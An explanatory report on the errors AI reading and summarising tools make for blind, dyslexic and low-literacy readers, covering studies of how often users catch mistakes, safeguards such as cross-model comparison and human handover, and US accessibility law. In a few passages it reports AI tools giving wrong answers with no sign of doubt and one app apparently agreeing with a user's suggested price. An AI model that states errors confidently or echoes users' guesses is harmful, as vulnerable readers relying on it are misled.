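A small Australian business lost the chance to bring a legal challenge because ChatGPT gave it an email address that did not exist. According to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address*, an incident register that quotes ABC News, the company wanted to contest official notices seizing A$80,000 worth of fireworks. It asked ChatGPT how to apply and emailed the application a day before the deadline. The New South Wales Industrial Relations Commission refused to accept the application or allow more time. The company also faces a bill of more than A$100,000 for destroying the fireworks.

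Most other known cases involve documents people sent to courts and tribunals. Ross Martin's *AI hallucinates at the FTT again* describes a British taxpayer who asked a tribunal to reinstate an appeal after missing a deadline to provide documents. The AI-written application still contained an instruction to insert a date, and three of the four cases it cited did not support its argument. The tribunal refused, though AI had not caused the original delay. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected or confirmed UK cases of false citations by October.

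Such lists can't show how often AI misleads people about their letters. Someone who gives up because an AI tool gave them the wrong deadline will never appear in a tribunal's records. Successes are also hard to interpret. Tech Times UK's *Man Uses ChatGPT to Fight Parking Charge That Rose to £300* (2026) reports that the company dropped the case before the hearing, for reasons that are unclear.

### Unopened letters and human helpers

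Even an imperfect summary may help someone who would otherwise leave the letter unread, because it can reveal that there is a decision to challenge. Kiplinger's *Benefits* quotes a US government agency's warning that mail also gets lost or delayed, and that people may learn they have missed a deadline only when they are at the doctor's without health insurance.

A relative who reads the letter has an advantage over a chatbot because they may know that the lodger is a student and see that the reduction shouldn't apply. But relatives also skip paragraphs and miscount days, and they learn about debts, illnesses or immigration problems the reader may want to keep private. In the invented letter, the helper might be the adult whose arrival reduced the payment. A stranger would learn the same details without knowing enough about the household to spot the exception.

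Professional help is safer, but professionals make mistakes too. *Closing the Loop* attributes 28% of legal malpractice claims to missed deadlines. In *Furlong Services Limited v HMRC*, reported in Solicitors Journal, solicitors' repeated procedural errors delayed a company's tax appeal by nine months, and the tribunal refused to extend the time limit. Professional help can also come too late if the first free appointment is after the deadline.

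### Restating a letter and advising on it

Restating a letter means giving its content in other words. Advising means applying that content to the reader's situation and recommending what to do, which requires facts and law that the letter may not contain. The table shows how the same question about the Housing Support letter could lead to either a restatement or advice.

| Question | Restating | Advising |
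|---|---|---|
| Do I have to repay the £70? | "The office may ask you to repay it." | "No, because the overpayment was their mistake." |
| How long do I have? | "You must ask for a review within 28 days of 2 June." | "You can ask later because you were in hospital." |
| Will my money go down? | "Yes, unless the other adult is a full-time student." | "No, because your daughter's course counts as full-time." |

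Anyone with the letter can check the restatements against it. The advice might be right, but checking it requires the benefit rules and more information about the family. Even turning "28 days" into "30 June" goes slightly beyond restating, because it depends on a rule for counting days.

A chatbot moves easily from restating a letter to giving advice because readers ask for it. Almost anyone who learns that a payment will fall would ask what to do about it, and the chatbot answers in the same confident tone it used to restate the letter. A model trained to be helpful can nearly always produce a plausible reply, even if it draws on the rules of another country or an earlier year.

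A good adviser would often ask a question before answering. *LexPilot* (2026) tests whether models do this, using 864 requests for legal help based on Chinese civil judgments. Some of the requests leave out facts needed for a definite conclusion, and legal experts checked that the missing facts mattered.

The models in Le's study were much better at rephrasing laws than at applying them to new situations, Le concludes, and examples accounted for 28% of all errors. Such mistakes are hard to spot from the wording. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that when models took a written exam for members of a Polish appeals body, examiners praised their style but found non-existent laws and misapplied rules in their answers.

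*Artificial intelligence folly called out by Fair Work Commission*, by the law firm Swaab, describes an Australian who relied on ChatGPT and brought an employment claim that the commission called "hopeless". The worker applied 919 days after the job ended, when the limit was 21 days. According to Swaab, the use of AI made no real difference to the commission's decision to refuse extra time, but the claim still wasted the commission's and the former employer's time.

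Refusing all advice would avoid some of these errors but leave many readers with a clear letter and no idea what to do. Liang and colleagues instead had their system choose whether to answer, ask for a missing fact, decline or refer the user to someone else. Adding this step raised the share of correct choices from 69% to 89%. The UK government's chatbot now also asks for clarification, after some people in the first pilot received no answer because their questions were ambiguous.

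## Whether readers can notice a mistake

A reader can catch an AI tool's mistake by comparing the output with the original, by asking another source, or by noticing that the output makes no sense. Blind readers and adults with low literacy often can't use the original, and readers have no reason to ask another source when an error sounds plausible. In two small studies, blind people missed about half of the errors, though neither study tested reading printed letters.

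### Three ways to catch an error

The faulty summary of the Housing Support letter gave the time limit as 28 days "from getting the letter" instead of 28 days from its date. Whether someone notices that error depends on how they read.

| Reader | Compare with the original | Ask another source | Notice that it makes no sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyslexia | Yes, slowly, one line at a time | Yes | Yes |
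| Blind, with an email or web page | Yes, with a screen reader | Yes | Yes, if they know the subject |
| Blind, with a paper letter | No | Yes, with a second app or a sighted person | Yes, if they know the subject |
| Low literacy | Often not, because the original is too hard | Yes, if someone can help | Less often, for lack of background knowledge |

People with low vision may fall into any of the first three rows, depending on whether magnification makes the print readable.

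A reader with dyslexia can check a deadline in a minute or two if they know which line to look at. But they would have to read the whole letter to find an exception the summary left out, and that would use up the time the summary saved.

*Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about technical documents and keeps the source PDF. The paper warns that keeping the PDF doesn't guarantee that a blind reader can practically check answers against it, and leaves that question to user testing.

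Readers need some knowledge of a subject to notice that something makes no sense. *More Than Just Access* (2026) reports that blind and low-vision interviewees found checking easiest when they already knew something about the content. One used their own expertise to catch a wrong measurement that the AI had given with no sign of doubt. An adult who has never dealt with a tribunal has no such knowledge to help them notice a wrong explanation of how to appeal.

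### What users of AI descriptions report

Between July and October 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind conducted the largest survey on this subject, questioning 1,735 US adults who used AI, of whom 1,070 had a disability (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Quagmire*). In August 2026, Hanuschock and Silverman published a closer analysis of the 622 respondents who used AI to describe pictures or read text from them. Among the 290 who were blind or had low vision, 93% used the tools to read text, compared with 60% of sighted users.

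Sixty-one blind and low-vision users (21%) reported that an AI description had made a mistake that hurt them, compared with 29 sighted users (9%). Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind people can't confirm a description by eye, and that some use the tools for riskier tasks such as reading medical or financial papers. About half of the blind and low-vision group also used AI descriptions every day, compared with 9% of sighted users, so they had far more chances to encounter a harmful error. The survey therefore can't show that any single description is riskier for a blind person.

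People can only self-report the mistakes they discovered. Someone who took the wrong dose and felt ill may never have connected the illness to the app. The true share who were harmed could well be above 21%, and harm is probably most underreported among people who have no way to check the app's output.

In the cases the survey describes, the users noticed the mistakes in time. One person used AI to read and complete tax forms that did not work with a screen reader. The tool gave information that "would have caused serious tax filing mistakes", which the person discovered only by checking with a human. The person whose app gave chewing instructions for a skin ointment could tell that they were wrong because they were absurd, and now always confirms such instructions with a human.

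Disabled people rated AI descriptions as more accurate than other users did. For automatic captions, which turn speech into text, the pattern reversed.

| Rating | Descriptions: disabled users | Descriptions: other users | Captions: disabled users | Captions: other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly accurate | 59% | 52% | 50% | 59% |
| Somewhat accurate | 27% | 36% | 45% | 36% |

One explanation is that people rate a tool more highly when they can't perceive its mistakes. Most of the disabled people who rated descriptions were blind or had low vision, while about nine in ten of the disabled people who rated captions could hear, so they could compare the words with the sound. But non-disabled users, who could also hear, rated captions more highly, perhaps because they depend on captions less and pay less attention to errors. Blind users may also be comparing a description with having none.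 The differences are under ten percentage points, and the survey did not test any of these explanations.

Asking a person to check an AI tool's reading means giving up some privacy. For sensitive material, 60% of description users would prefer an AI tool to a human reader if the tool did not save or share the images, but only 17% of disabled users and 28% of others would if it shared them with a technology company. Many apps send pictures to a company's servers, so a blind person may have to choose between sharing a bank statement with a company and showing it to another person, and a careful check means doing both.

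### How blind people check

The fullest account of checking methods dates from before most blind people had multimodal models. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people, 25 of them totally blind, in September and October 2023. All used Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI, the GPT-4 feature in Be My Eyes. The interviewees described four methods of checking.

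- They tried the apps on familiar things first. One person photographed a bar they knew well, and Be My AI listed brands that the bar did not sell.
- They used touch and sound, for example by shaking a can to tell beans from corn.
- They asked sighted people, on purpose when the matter was important and in passing when it was not.
- They compared apps or devices. One person scanned letters from college with a portable scanner as well as with Seeing AI.

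Only the first two methods need no other people or extra equipment, and touch doesn't help with a printed sentence. For text, the people interviewed relied heavily on context. They knew that "dot corn" in a web address meant "dot com", and one described making such corrections as "second nature".

This skill works on garbled text, but it didn't help one participant whose work document gave a deadline as 10/01, meaning 10 January. Seeing AI read it as October 1st, which is also a plausible date. Multimodal models make more errors of this kind and fewer like "dot corn", so years of practice with older software may not prepare people to notice them.

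In *Say It My Way* (2026), 11 blind people kept diaries of 363 exchanges with Be My AI. They checked text less often than they checked descriptions or the location of objects, and generally trusted a reading that matched their expectations. One participant assumed that the app "would not invent information". The app told another that a bag of salad had expired in February 2024. That participant knew the salad couldn't be that old, but probably wouldn't have noticed a date that was wrong by three days. A few people accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which were difficult to check.

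Participants were more careful when more was at stake. For medicine labels, test dates and medical reports, they preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools.

Some users also questioned the app's answers directly. When it gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, one user asked whether the label read $69.99, and the app answered yes. The researchers could not tell whether it had reprocessed the picture or only repeated the user's suggestion. Taking a new photograph and asking for the price without suggesting an answer would have been a better test.

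People may also misjudge where an error came from. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) found that after minor errors, participants often blamed their own aim or lighting instead of the model. Poor photographs do cause errors, so the guess is reasonable, but someone who always makes it will keep overestimating how well the model reads.

### How many errors people catch

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured how often users noticed errors instead of relying on what users reported. Twelve blind and low-vision people tried to identify 15 groceries at home with an app the researchers had built. They photographed each item, heard a label and judged whether it was right, then went through all 15 again. The app was right 76% of the time. On average, participants caught 49% of its errors, and they did no better in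 the second round, although they decided faster.

The checks still helped somewhat. Participants accepted an average of 25.5 labels as correct, of which 3.7 were wrong. This error rate of about 14% would have been 24% if they had accepted every label. On average, they also rejected just under one correct label.

These results don't transfer directly to letters. Participants could handle the groceries, although some pairs, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, feel identical. Readers can't check a sentence by touch, but they do have its context. The interviews covered 20 combinations of a person and an app, and in nine of them the person said they never checked the app's output. Some trusted the app, and others thought its errors were easy to spot. One participant said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know."

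Readers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, cite research in which blind and low-vision people who accepted an answer were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right. The high trust ratings in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues fit this pattern. So do the results for Google's simplified texts, which gave readers confidence even where accuracy barely changed.

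Checking an AI's work helps, but people still miss some mistakes. *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It* (Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 12 blind people who used AI on spreadsheets. All of them checked the results. The researchers observed 18 errors. Fifteen were visual, such as a missing chart or the wrong colour in a cell, and participants missed about half of these.

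Nine of the 12 asked a second AI model, which sometimes gave them false confidence because models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an app misreads 4% of labels and a second app repeats half of those mistakes, because the same smudge affects both or both favor the same likely word. Comparing the two would expose only the other half, and they would agree on a wrong reading for 2% of labels. Comparing the four models that all read "cirto" as "Grito" would not have exposed that mistake.

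Asking the AI to explain its answer can make mistakes harder to notice. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who judged AI answers with an AI-written explanation trusted the AI more and were worse at detecting its errors than those who had only the source document.

### A comparison with faulty translations

Most of this research involves blind people. For adults with low literacy, a study of machine translation is a useful comparison, because someone who knows no Spanish cannot check a translation against the Spanish text, even with that text in front of them.

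Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. To help an imaginary Spanish speaker find a lost item, each visitor read four messages in Spanish and in English translation, and chose which of two pictures matched each one. Only the middle two translations contained errors. Some errors only made the English odd, such as "bristle instrument" for a string instrument. Others changed the meaning. In one message the speaker had stepped on letters in many languages, which pointed to a decorated floor, but the translation had "write letters", which pointed to a wall of sticky notes.

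| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed odd English | Noticed changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes |

The table shows which errors lowered each group's ratings of the translation, so it does not describe every visitor. When a translation pointed to the wrong picture, people with little or no Spanish chose correctly less often, but people with high proficiency were no less accurate.

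The result for odd English is surprising because readers don't need Spanish to see that "bristle instrument" is strange. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people without Spanish relied on bad translations because they had no way to judge them, not because they felt sure of them. Visitors who lost points through a misleading translation were more likely to report comparing the two texts, but the comparison failed without good Spanish.

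An adult with low literacy has one advantage over the museum visitors, because they speak the language of the letter and can listen to the original. But the visitors had chosen to take part in a language study and could read the English comfortably, though little depended on the outcome. The study suggests that putting the original beside a simplified version, as some organisations do, will help readers who can nearly manage the original much more than it helps those who can't.

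### When a check is worth the effort

Few people check everything AI tells them. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 13% said they always did. Those who didn't check mentioned low stakes, trust in the AI and lack of time. One person used AI to be quick and called checking "an extra step".

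These reasons amount to a simple rule. A check pays when

p × L > c

where p is the chance of an error, L is the loss it would cause and c is the cost of checking. Most checks miss some errors. If a check catches a share d of them, it pays when

p × d × L > c

Blind users in *I look at it as the king of knowledge* gave similar factors: the context, the stakes, how easily they can verify the answer and how believable it is.

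Some readers need much longer than others to check what an AI tells them. Participants in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) described following AI instructions for their computers, listening to the screen reader after every step and sometimes undoing the step to be safe. Checks that take a sighted person seconds could take them minutes or longer.

In the invented example below, each reader has a summary of a letter. There is a 2% chance that the summary contains a serious error, which would cost £200. Each reader's time is worth £12 an hour.

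| Reader | Check | Cost | Errors caught | Expected saving | Worth it? | Errors left in 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and sighted | Looks at the original for 1 minute | £0.20 | 90% | £3.60 | Yes | 2 |
| Dyslexia | Reads the key lines for 10 minutes | £2.00 | 90% | £3.60 | Yes | 2 |
| Blind, paper letter | Spends 30 minutes visiting a neighbour | £6.00 | 90% | £3.60 | No | 20 |
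| Low literacy | Struggles with the original for 10 minutes | £2.00 | 25% | £1.00 | No | 20 |

All four make a sensible choice, yet the last two are left with ten times as many undetected errors as the first two. The reader with dyslexia avoids most errors but spends ten times as long doing so as the fluent reader. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) similarly argues that when blind people over-trust AI, the fault lies with systems that give them no accessible way to detect errors, not with their judgement. If the neighbour could look at the letter over a five-minute video call, the check would cost £1 and would be worth making for the blind reader.

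The neighbour's help is more valuable when the stakes are higher. If the error would cost £2,000, that help saves an expected £36, which is well worth the half-hour. This matches what blind people report doing with medicine labels. The reader with low literacy is also better off visiting the neighbour, because they would still miss three errors in four if they struggled through the original alone.

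The rule only works if the reader has a fair idea of p, and the more errors readers miss, the more they will tend to underestimate it. Suppose the blind reader has noticed only one in ten of the app's past errors. The app then seems to be wrong 0.2% of the time instead of 2%. Even with £2,000 at stake, the expected saving appears to be only £3.60, so the reader stays at home.

Many people save effort by checking only what looks wrong. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% described checking when a result seemed suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This catches absurd errors, but Kelley and colleagues point out that it fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot. Most of the dangerous errors in medicine and benefits letters are hard to spot.

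### Skilled users and the value of independence

Many blind people would find this account too pessimistic. For *Everyday Uncertainty*, Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 blind screen-reader users, who expected errors from both AI and human helpers and had built their habits around them. One had ChatGPT outline an article and then read the article anyway, because he did not fully trust the outline. Another estimated that half the links Gemini gave him were wrong or dead, but used its answers to find search terms. Several did not use AI for anything important.

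People can also have good reasons to accept some risk. A sighted helper may be busy, careless or nosy, and having to ask for help with every letter is itself a loss of independence. Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) studied trust and privacy in disabled people's use of generative AI, and their title, *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, describes the compromise. Under the rule, lost independence and privacy count as drawbacks of checking. Someone who values them highly is entitled to check less with other people and accept more errors.

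However, even a well-calibrated user can't tell which answers are wrong. Someone who knows that an app misreads one label in 50 can decide which labels to check with a second reader, but can't tell which ones the app has misread. One of Tang's co-authors, who is blind, tested Be My AI on a radiator's control panel by switching the buttons on and off to see whether the descriptions changed correctly. The app reported a green power button when the light was off. He discovered the mistake only when he compared notes with his partner.

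The people in these studies are also unusually experienced. Many were recruited through blindness organisations and used several apps every week. *Say It My Way* describes only one participant as new to this kind of tool, and that person had no difficulty trusting it because the results so far had seemed good. Someone who loses their sight at 75, or an adult with low literacy who has just discovered that a phone can explain a letter, is just as new to these tools and may have nobody to warn them about mistakes.

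## Preventing errors, and who is responsible for them

Safeguards in a reading tool can catch many mistakes, but each works on only one or two kinds of error, and few have been properly tested with the people who depend on them. A sender who makes the original document accessible removes several sources of error. US and European laws place most duties on senders, so a reader whose own chatbot gets something wrong usually bears the loss.

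### Copying doses, dates and amounts exactly

The simplest safeguard stops the language model from writing the riskiest items. An ordinary program replaces every dose, date and amount in the text with a placeholder. The model rewrites the sentences around the placeholders, and the program then puts the original items back. A looser version lets the model write freely, then checks that every number in the new text also appears in the original.

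DFT-GEN, which protects names, numbers and instructions, scored best in its designers' pilot with dyslexic adults. It also improved the layout, so the pilot can't show how much the protection contributed to the scores.

The faulty summary of the Housing Support letter would pass the number check because its amounts, start date and 28 days all match the letter. The errors are in the words around them. A program could also look for missing words such as "not", "unless" and "only", which would have flagged the missing exception for students. But it would also raise false alarms, because a summary can drop "not" without changing the meaning, as when "do not take more than two" becomes "take two at most".

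Exact copying also preserves any earlier mistake. If the software misreads 200 mg in the photograph as 100 mg, the program will copy the wrong dose unchanged.

### Linking each sentence to its source

A summary can link each sentence to the passage it came from, and a listener can press a key to hear the original passage. Someone checking a deadline then hears one sentence instead of searching the whole letter. Software can also use these links to check the summary. When Liang and colleagues had their tenancy system check its statements this way, serious failures fell by about a third.

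Readers don't always follow links to the source. Some QuickCue users never opened the reviews behind its summaries. A link may also lead to a passage that is on the right subject but doesn't support the sentence. An adult with low literacy who follows the link will hear the same wording that was hard to understand originally.

Links can't reveal an omission, since a missing sentence has no link. It helps if the tool also lists every sentence in the original that the summary doesn't draw on. For the Housing Support letter, that list would include the student exception. This works well for one page, but a short summary of a 20-page document leaves most sentences unused, so the software again has to estimate which of them matter.

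### Comparing several models' answers

Many blind people already run the same picture through two or three apps. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) automated this in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. Their program sends a photograph to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three times each. Another model splits the nine descriptions into single facts, groups facts about the same thing, and summarizes where the models' descriptions agree, where they conflict and what only one model included. A user might hear that a table top is marble in 56% of the descriptions, glass in 33% and wood in 11%.

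Fifteen blind people, six of whom could perceive light, tried to find unreliable claims about nine pictures. For each picture, they received one description, a plain list of all nine descriptions, or the program's combined versions. The table shows the totals for all participants.

| | One description | List of nine | Combined versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged as unreliable | 24 | 101 | 118 |
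| Correctly flagged as false or speculative | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating (out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

The remaining flags concerned opinions or were irrelevant. People flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined versions as with one description, partly because nine descriptions contain more claims, and therefore more mistakes, than one. The study doesn't report what share of the available errors people caught, which a user would most want to know. The researchers also chose pictures likely to make models disagree.

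Still, people given a single description, with nothing to compare it to, have little basis for judging its accuracy. One participant judged a chart description very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", although it had among the most factual errors in the study. Thirteen of the 15 participants found the plain list too much to take in by ear, so the summarising step seems necessary.

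The weakness is that participants came to rely almost completely on disagreement between the models, which prompted 94% of the flags with the combined versions and 96% with the list. They sometimes rejected a true detail because only some models had mentioned it, and an error that all the models share, such as "Grito" for "cirto", would produce no disagreement to alert them. Adding a classical OCR program to the comparison should help with print, because it depends less on expected wording and tends to make different mistakes.

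### Asking for a better photograph or declining to answer

A tool can avoid some errors by prompting the user to take another picture. In the Cornell diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, participants wanted instructions they could follow without sight. Two of them said an app should detect an upside-down receipt and tell them to keep the phone still and turn the paper. A totally blind respondent quoted by Hanuschock and Silverman wanted the phone to turn on its torch automatically when the room was too dark.

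The rule for checking also applies to when the tool should ask for another photograph. Suppose taking one uses 20p worth of time and resolves any doubt. For a tin of soup, where a mistake costs £1, the app should ask only if the chance of error is above 20%. For a medicine, where a mistake might cost £2,000, it should ask if the chance is above 0.01%. An app with one fixed threshold will therefore either annoy users with too many requests about food or ask too rarely to be safe with medicines.

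It is hard to get a model to recognise when it can't read something. Most of the small models tested by Karamolegkou and colleagues answered questions that had no answer in the video, and instructions to decline made some of them decline too often. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training is partly the cause, because people rate answers during training and dislike being told "I am unsure". An ordinary program can check a picture for blur, glare and print running off the edge without using the language model, so its requests for a new picture are more dependable than the model's own reports of uncertainty. This check can't help when the print is sharp but the model misreads it.

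### Handing over to a person

When the tool can't resolve a doubt, it can connect the reader to a person who can. Be My Eyes connects users to volunteers, and Aira, a similar service, employs trained agents. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an analysis of 10,022 Aira calls in which people asked for help with everyday tasks, including reading.

For a medicine, a pharmacist is a better choice than a volunteer because a pharmacist can compare the label with the prescription, not just read it out. However, pharmacies close at night, and handing over to a person takes time and reduces privacy, which leads people to skip checks. Handing over also depends on the tool detecting when it should stop. The app that told a user to chew an ointment did not indicate any uncertainty, so a rule to hand over uncertain cases would not have applied.

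### Expert review before release

Expert review is the strongest safeguard, but it is also the hardest for readers to arrange themselves. The Munich radiologists found and corrected severe errors before any patient saw them. Translation is a further test, because a translated discharge sheet can go wrong in the same ways as a simplified one.

Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, compared AI and professional translations of 148 sections from 34 real discharge instructions. Unreviewed AI translations were no worse than professional ones on some measures in Spanish, but were consistently worse in Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. In *Evaluating Human-in-the-loop Strategies for Artificial Intelligence-enabled Translation*, linguists, clinicians and family caregivers judged translations into six languages.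 ChatGPT-4o's unreviewed translations were inconsistent, and were worst in languages with little text online. After a person reviewed them, they were as good as fully professional translations in all six languages, and often better.

Reviewers get tired, though, and have little reason to check a fluent draft closely. A reviewer who reads only the new version will also miss anything left out of it. The method requires an organisation that employs experts and sends out the document itself, so nobody reviews the answers that readers get on their own phones.

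### Nine behaviours for a visual assistant

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues used their diary study and earlier research to draw up nine behaviours for AI systems that help blind and low-vision people. The examples in the table apply these behaviours to print.

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral, factual language | "A letter from the hospital", without calling it worrying |
| Agreeing on a style early | Asks whether the user prefers short or long answers |
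| Working towards the user's goal | Asks whether the user wants the dose or the whole label |
| Guidance on picture quality | "Turn the bottle slowly to the left until you hear a tone" |
| Giving all relevant information, with caveats | Reads a faint warning and mentions that the print is faint |
| Awareness of the user's situation | Switches to voice control when the user's hands are full |
| Protecting privacy | Warns that an address is in the picture |
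| Stating uncertainty | "The number is probably 15, but it could be 10" |
| Handing over | Sends a question about mixing medicines to a pharmacist |

The researchers propose teaching these behaviours through the model's training, the instructions an app gives the model, and settings the user controls. They have not yet tested whether a system that behaves this way causes fewer mistakes.

Two of the behaviours conflict with safe abstention. One participant wanted best-effort guesses with a caveat instead of silence, which is surely right for the colour of a shirt. But with a dose, a listener may remember "15" and forget "probably". A caveat is also useful only if the model is wrong more often when it expresses doubt. It might be safer for the tool to guess freely about ordinary objects but withhold a doubtful dose until it has a second photograph.

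### One medicine label with several safeguards

Here is an invented label for a real medicine, methotrexate, which many people take once a week for arthritis. Taking it every day by mistake can be fatal.

> Methotrexate 2.5 mg tablets. Take FOUR tablets ONCE A WEEK on Monday. Do not take ibuprofen unless your doctor agrees.

A blind person photographs a medicine bottle and asks an app for the instructions in simple words. The print runs off the edge of the picture, so the app prompts the person to turn the bottle. From the second picture, a multimodal model reads "once a day", the most common wording on medicine labels, while a classical OCR program reads "ONCE A WFEK". Because the two disagree, the app prompts the person to take a third picture, and both read "once a week" from it.

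The app then locks "2.5 mg", "four tablets", "once a week" and "Monday" before a language model rewrites the rest. The model's first draft leaves out the ibuprofen warning. The app detects that no sentence links back to the last line of the label and adds the warning. The person can hear the original wording of any sentence. If the third picture had failed too, the app would have read the pharmacy's phone number aloud instead of a dose.

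An invented calculation shows how much such a combination might achieve. Suppose 40 in 1,000 readings would otherwise contain a dangerous error.

| Error | Before | Safeguard | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print blurred or cut off | 12 | Check of the photograph | 3 |
| Clear print misread | 8 | Comparison of two readings | 4 |
| Dose or timing changed in rewriting | 10 | Exact copying | 1 |
| Warning left out | 10 | List of unused sentences | 3 |
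| Total | 40 | | 11 |

The safeguards let through 11 errors in 1,000 readings, because most errors can be stopped by only one safeguard. Exact copying, for example, does not help when the model leaves out a warning. Multiplying the four failure rates together would give fewer than one error in 1,000 readings, but that calculation assumes that every safeguard works on every kind of error.

Each safeguard also interrupts some readings that were fine. If each one does so 5% of the time, independently of the others, the share of good readings with at least one needless interruption is

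1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

People who meet a false alarm on every fifth label may start to ignore the alarms or switch them off.

### Making the original accessible

A talking prescription label does not need to be photographed. With ScripTalk, an American system, the pharmacist attaches a small radio tag that holds the label's text, and a reading device or phone app reads it aloud. This avoids errors caused by glare, curved glass or guesswork. The system will still repeat a mistake in the pharmacy's record and read a confusing instruction as written. EU law requires medicine boxes to show the medicine's name in braille. The name helps braille readers tell boxes apart but does not include how many tablets to take.

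A properly structured digital letter does the same for official post. If the file contains real text, marked headings and labelled tables, a screen reader can read it directly. The recipient can also check an AI summary against it, which makes the AI tools safer to use.

Neither format helps people who can't understand the words. To help them, the sender has to write a plainer letter and test it on people who will receive it. This costs little per letter when many people get the same one. An office that spends £10,000 rewriting and testing a template for 100,000 letters pays 10p a letter. If it leaves the template as it is, and 10,000 recipients put their letters through a chatbot that makes a serious error 1% of the time, 100 people are misinformed, each in a different way. A tested template can also contain a mistake, which would reach everyone, but a single complaint is enough to get it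 corrected for all later recipients.

### Whether AI helps readers or excuses senders

The case for AI is strongest for documents that nobody will make accessible, such as a landlord's handwritten note, a shop's own-brand packet, an old letter or anything from abroad. Even where the law requires an accessible version, the reader may have to ask for it and could miss a deadline while waiting. Accessible originals also cost money. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) puts the cost of accessible websites and apps for US state and local governments at $16.9 billion in the first year and about $2 billion a year after that.

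The opposing argument is that senders who know everyone has a chatbot have less reason to write clearly or label a PDF. The reader then has to do the work and bear the risk of error. The same Justice Department document supports this concern, perhaps unintentionally. It delays the accessibility rules partly because generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale". If the technology is too unreliable for a public body with staff to check the results, it can hardly be an adequate substitute for accessible documents when a blind person uses it alone. The document also notes that public bodies have been using generative AI to produce large amounts of new material, some of which may be inaccessible.

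Both arguments are sound, and they conflict only if a sender can comply by relying on the reader's AI. A blind person should be free to use any app on any letter, but the office that sent the letter should still have to supply a version that doesn't need the app. Accessibility organisations quoted by the Department of Justice say that even complex material can be made accessible when designers plan for it from the start, so making new documents accessible should cost much less than repairing old ones.

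### Effective communication in US law

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires state and local governments, and businesses such as pharmacies and hospitals, to communicate as effectively with disabled people as with others. Organisations that receive federal money have similar duties under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act. Any of these organisations may have to supply braille, large print, audio, an accessible file or a "qualified reader", which the regulations define as a person who can read effectively, accurately and impartially. Public bodies must give priority to the format the disabled person asks for and provide it promptly, in a way that protects privacy and independence. They can refuse if doing so would impose an undue burden or fundamentally alter the service.

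These regulations predate chatbots, but they define a qualified reader as a person, which weakens any argument by a public body that an app now does the job. The error rates measured so far would also make it hard to show that the app reads accurately. A recent voting case gives another reason to doubt the argument. *Federal Court Rules California Vote-by-Mail Program Discriminates Against Class of Voters* (Maccarone, 2026) reports that a federal court found California in breach of the ADA for making blind voters and others with print disabilities rely on other people to return their ballots. The case concerned ballots and human helpers, so it doesn't settle whether a sender may rely on the recipient's software.

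Of the three groups of readers, adults with low literacy have the weakest legal claim to a clearer original document. Dyslexia can qualify as a disability under the ADA, but low literacy alone does not, so an adult who never learned to read well has no right under that law to a plainer letter. The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write clearly about benefits and taxes, but it doesn't cover states or companies, and nobody can sue to enforce it.

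### The delayed rule on public websites

In 2024, the Justice Department adopted the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.1, level AA, as the technical standard for the websites and apps of state and local governments. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did the same for organisations it funds. Both departments have since postponed their deadlines by a year, HHS in its *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026).

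| Organisation | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Governments of areas with 50,000 people or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller governments and special districts | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |
| Health-funded bodies with 15 or more employees | 11 May 2026 | 11 May 2027 |
| Smaller health-funded bodies | 10 May 2027 | 10 May 2028 |

The Justice Department estimates that its delay saves public bodies $2.8 billion over ten years. Its table implies that about $1.7 billion of this comes from one year less of routine accessibility work, and the rest from paying the initial costs later. The department gives no figure for what disabled people lose in that year.

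The National Federation of the Blind sued both departments on 21 May 2026. According to Jenkins and Vu (2026), lawyers who follow disability cases, it argues that the departments should have consulted the public first and that the delay is arbitrary. The federation describes the postponed requirements as critical for access to government and healthcare online. *Title II Accessibility*, a guide for lawyers, reports that the federation asked the court to decide the case without a trial and that the case was still pending on 10 November 2026. The guide stresses that the delay changes only the timetable for the technical standard. The ADA already requires access, and the Justice Department agrees that it does, but the department is also considering changes to the substance of the rule.

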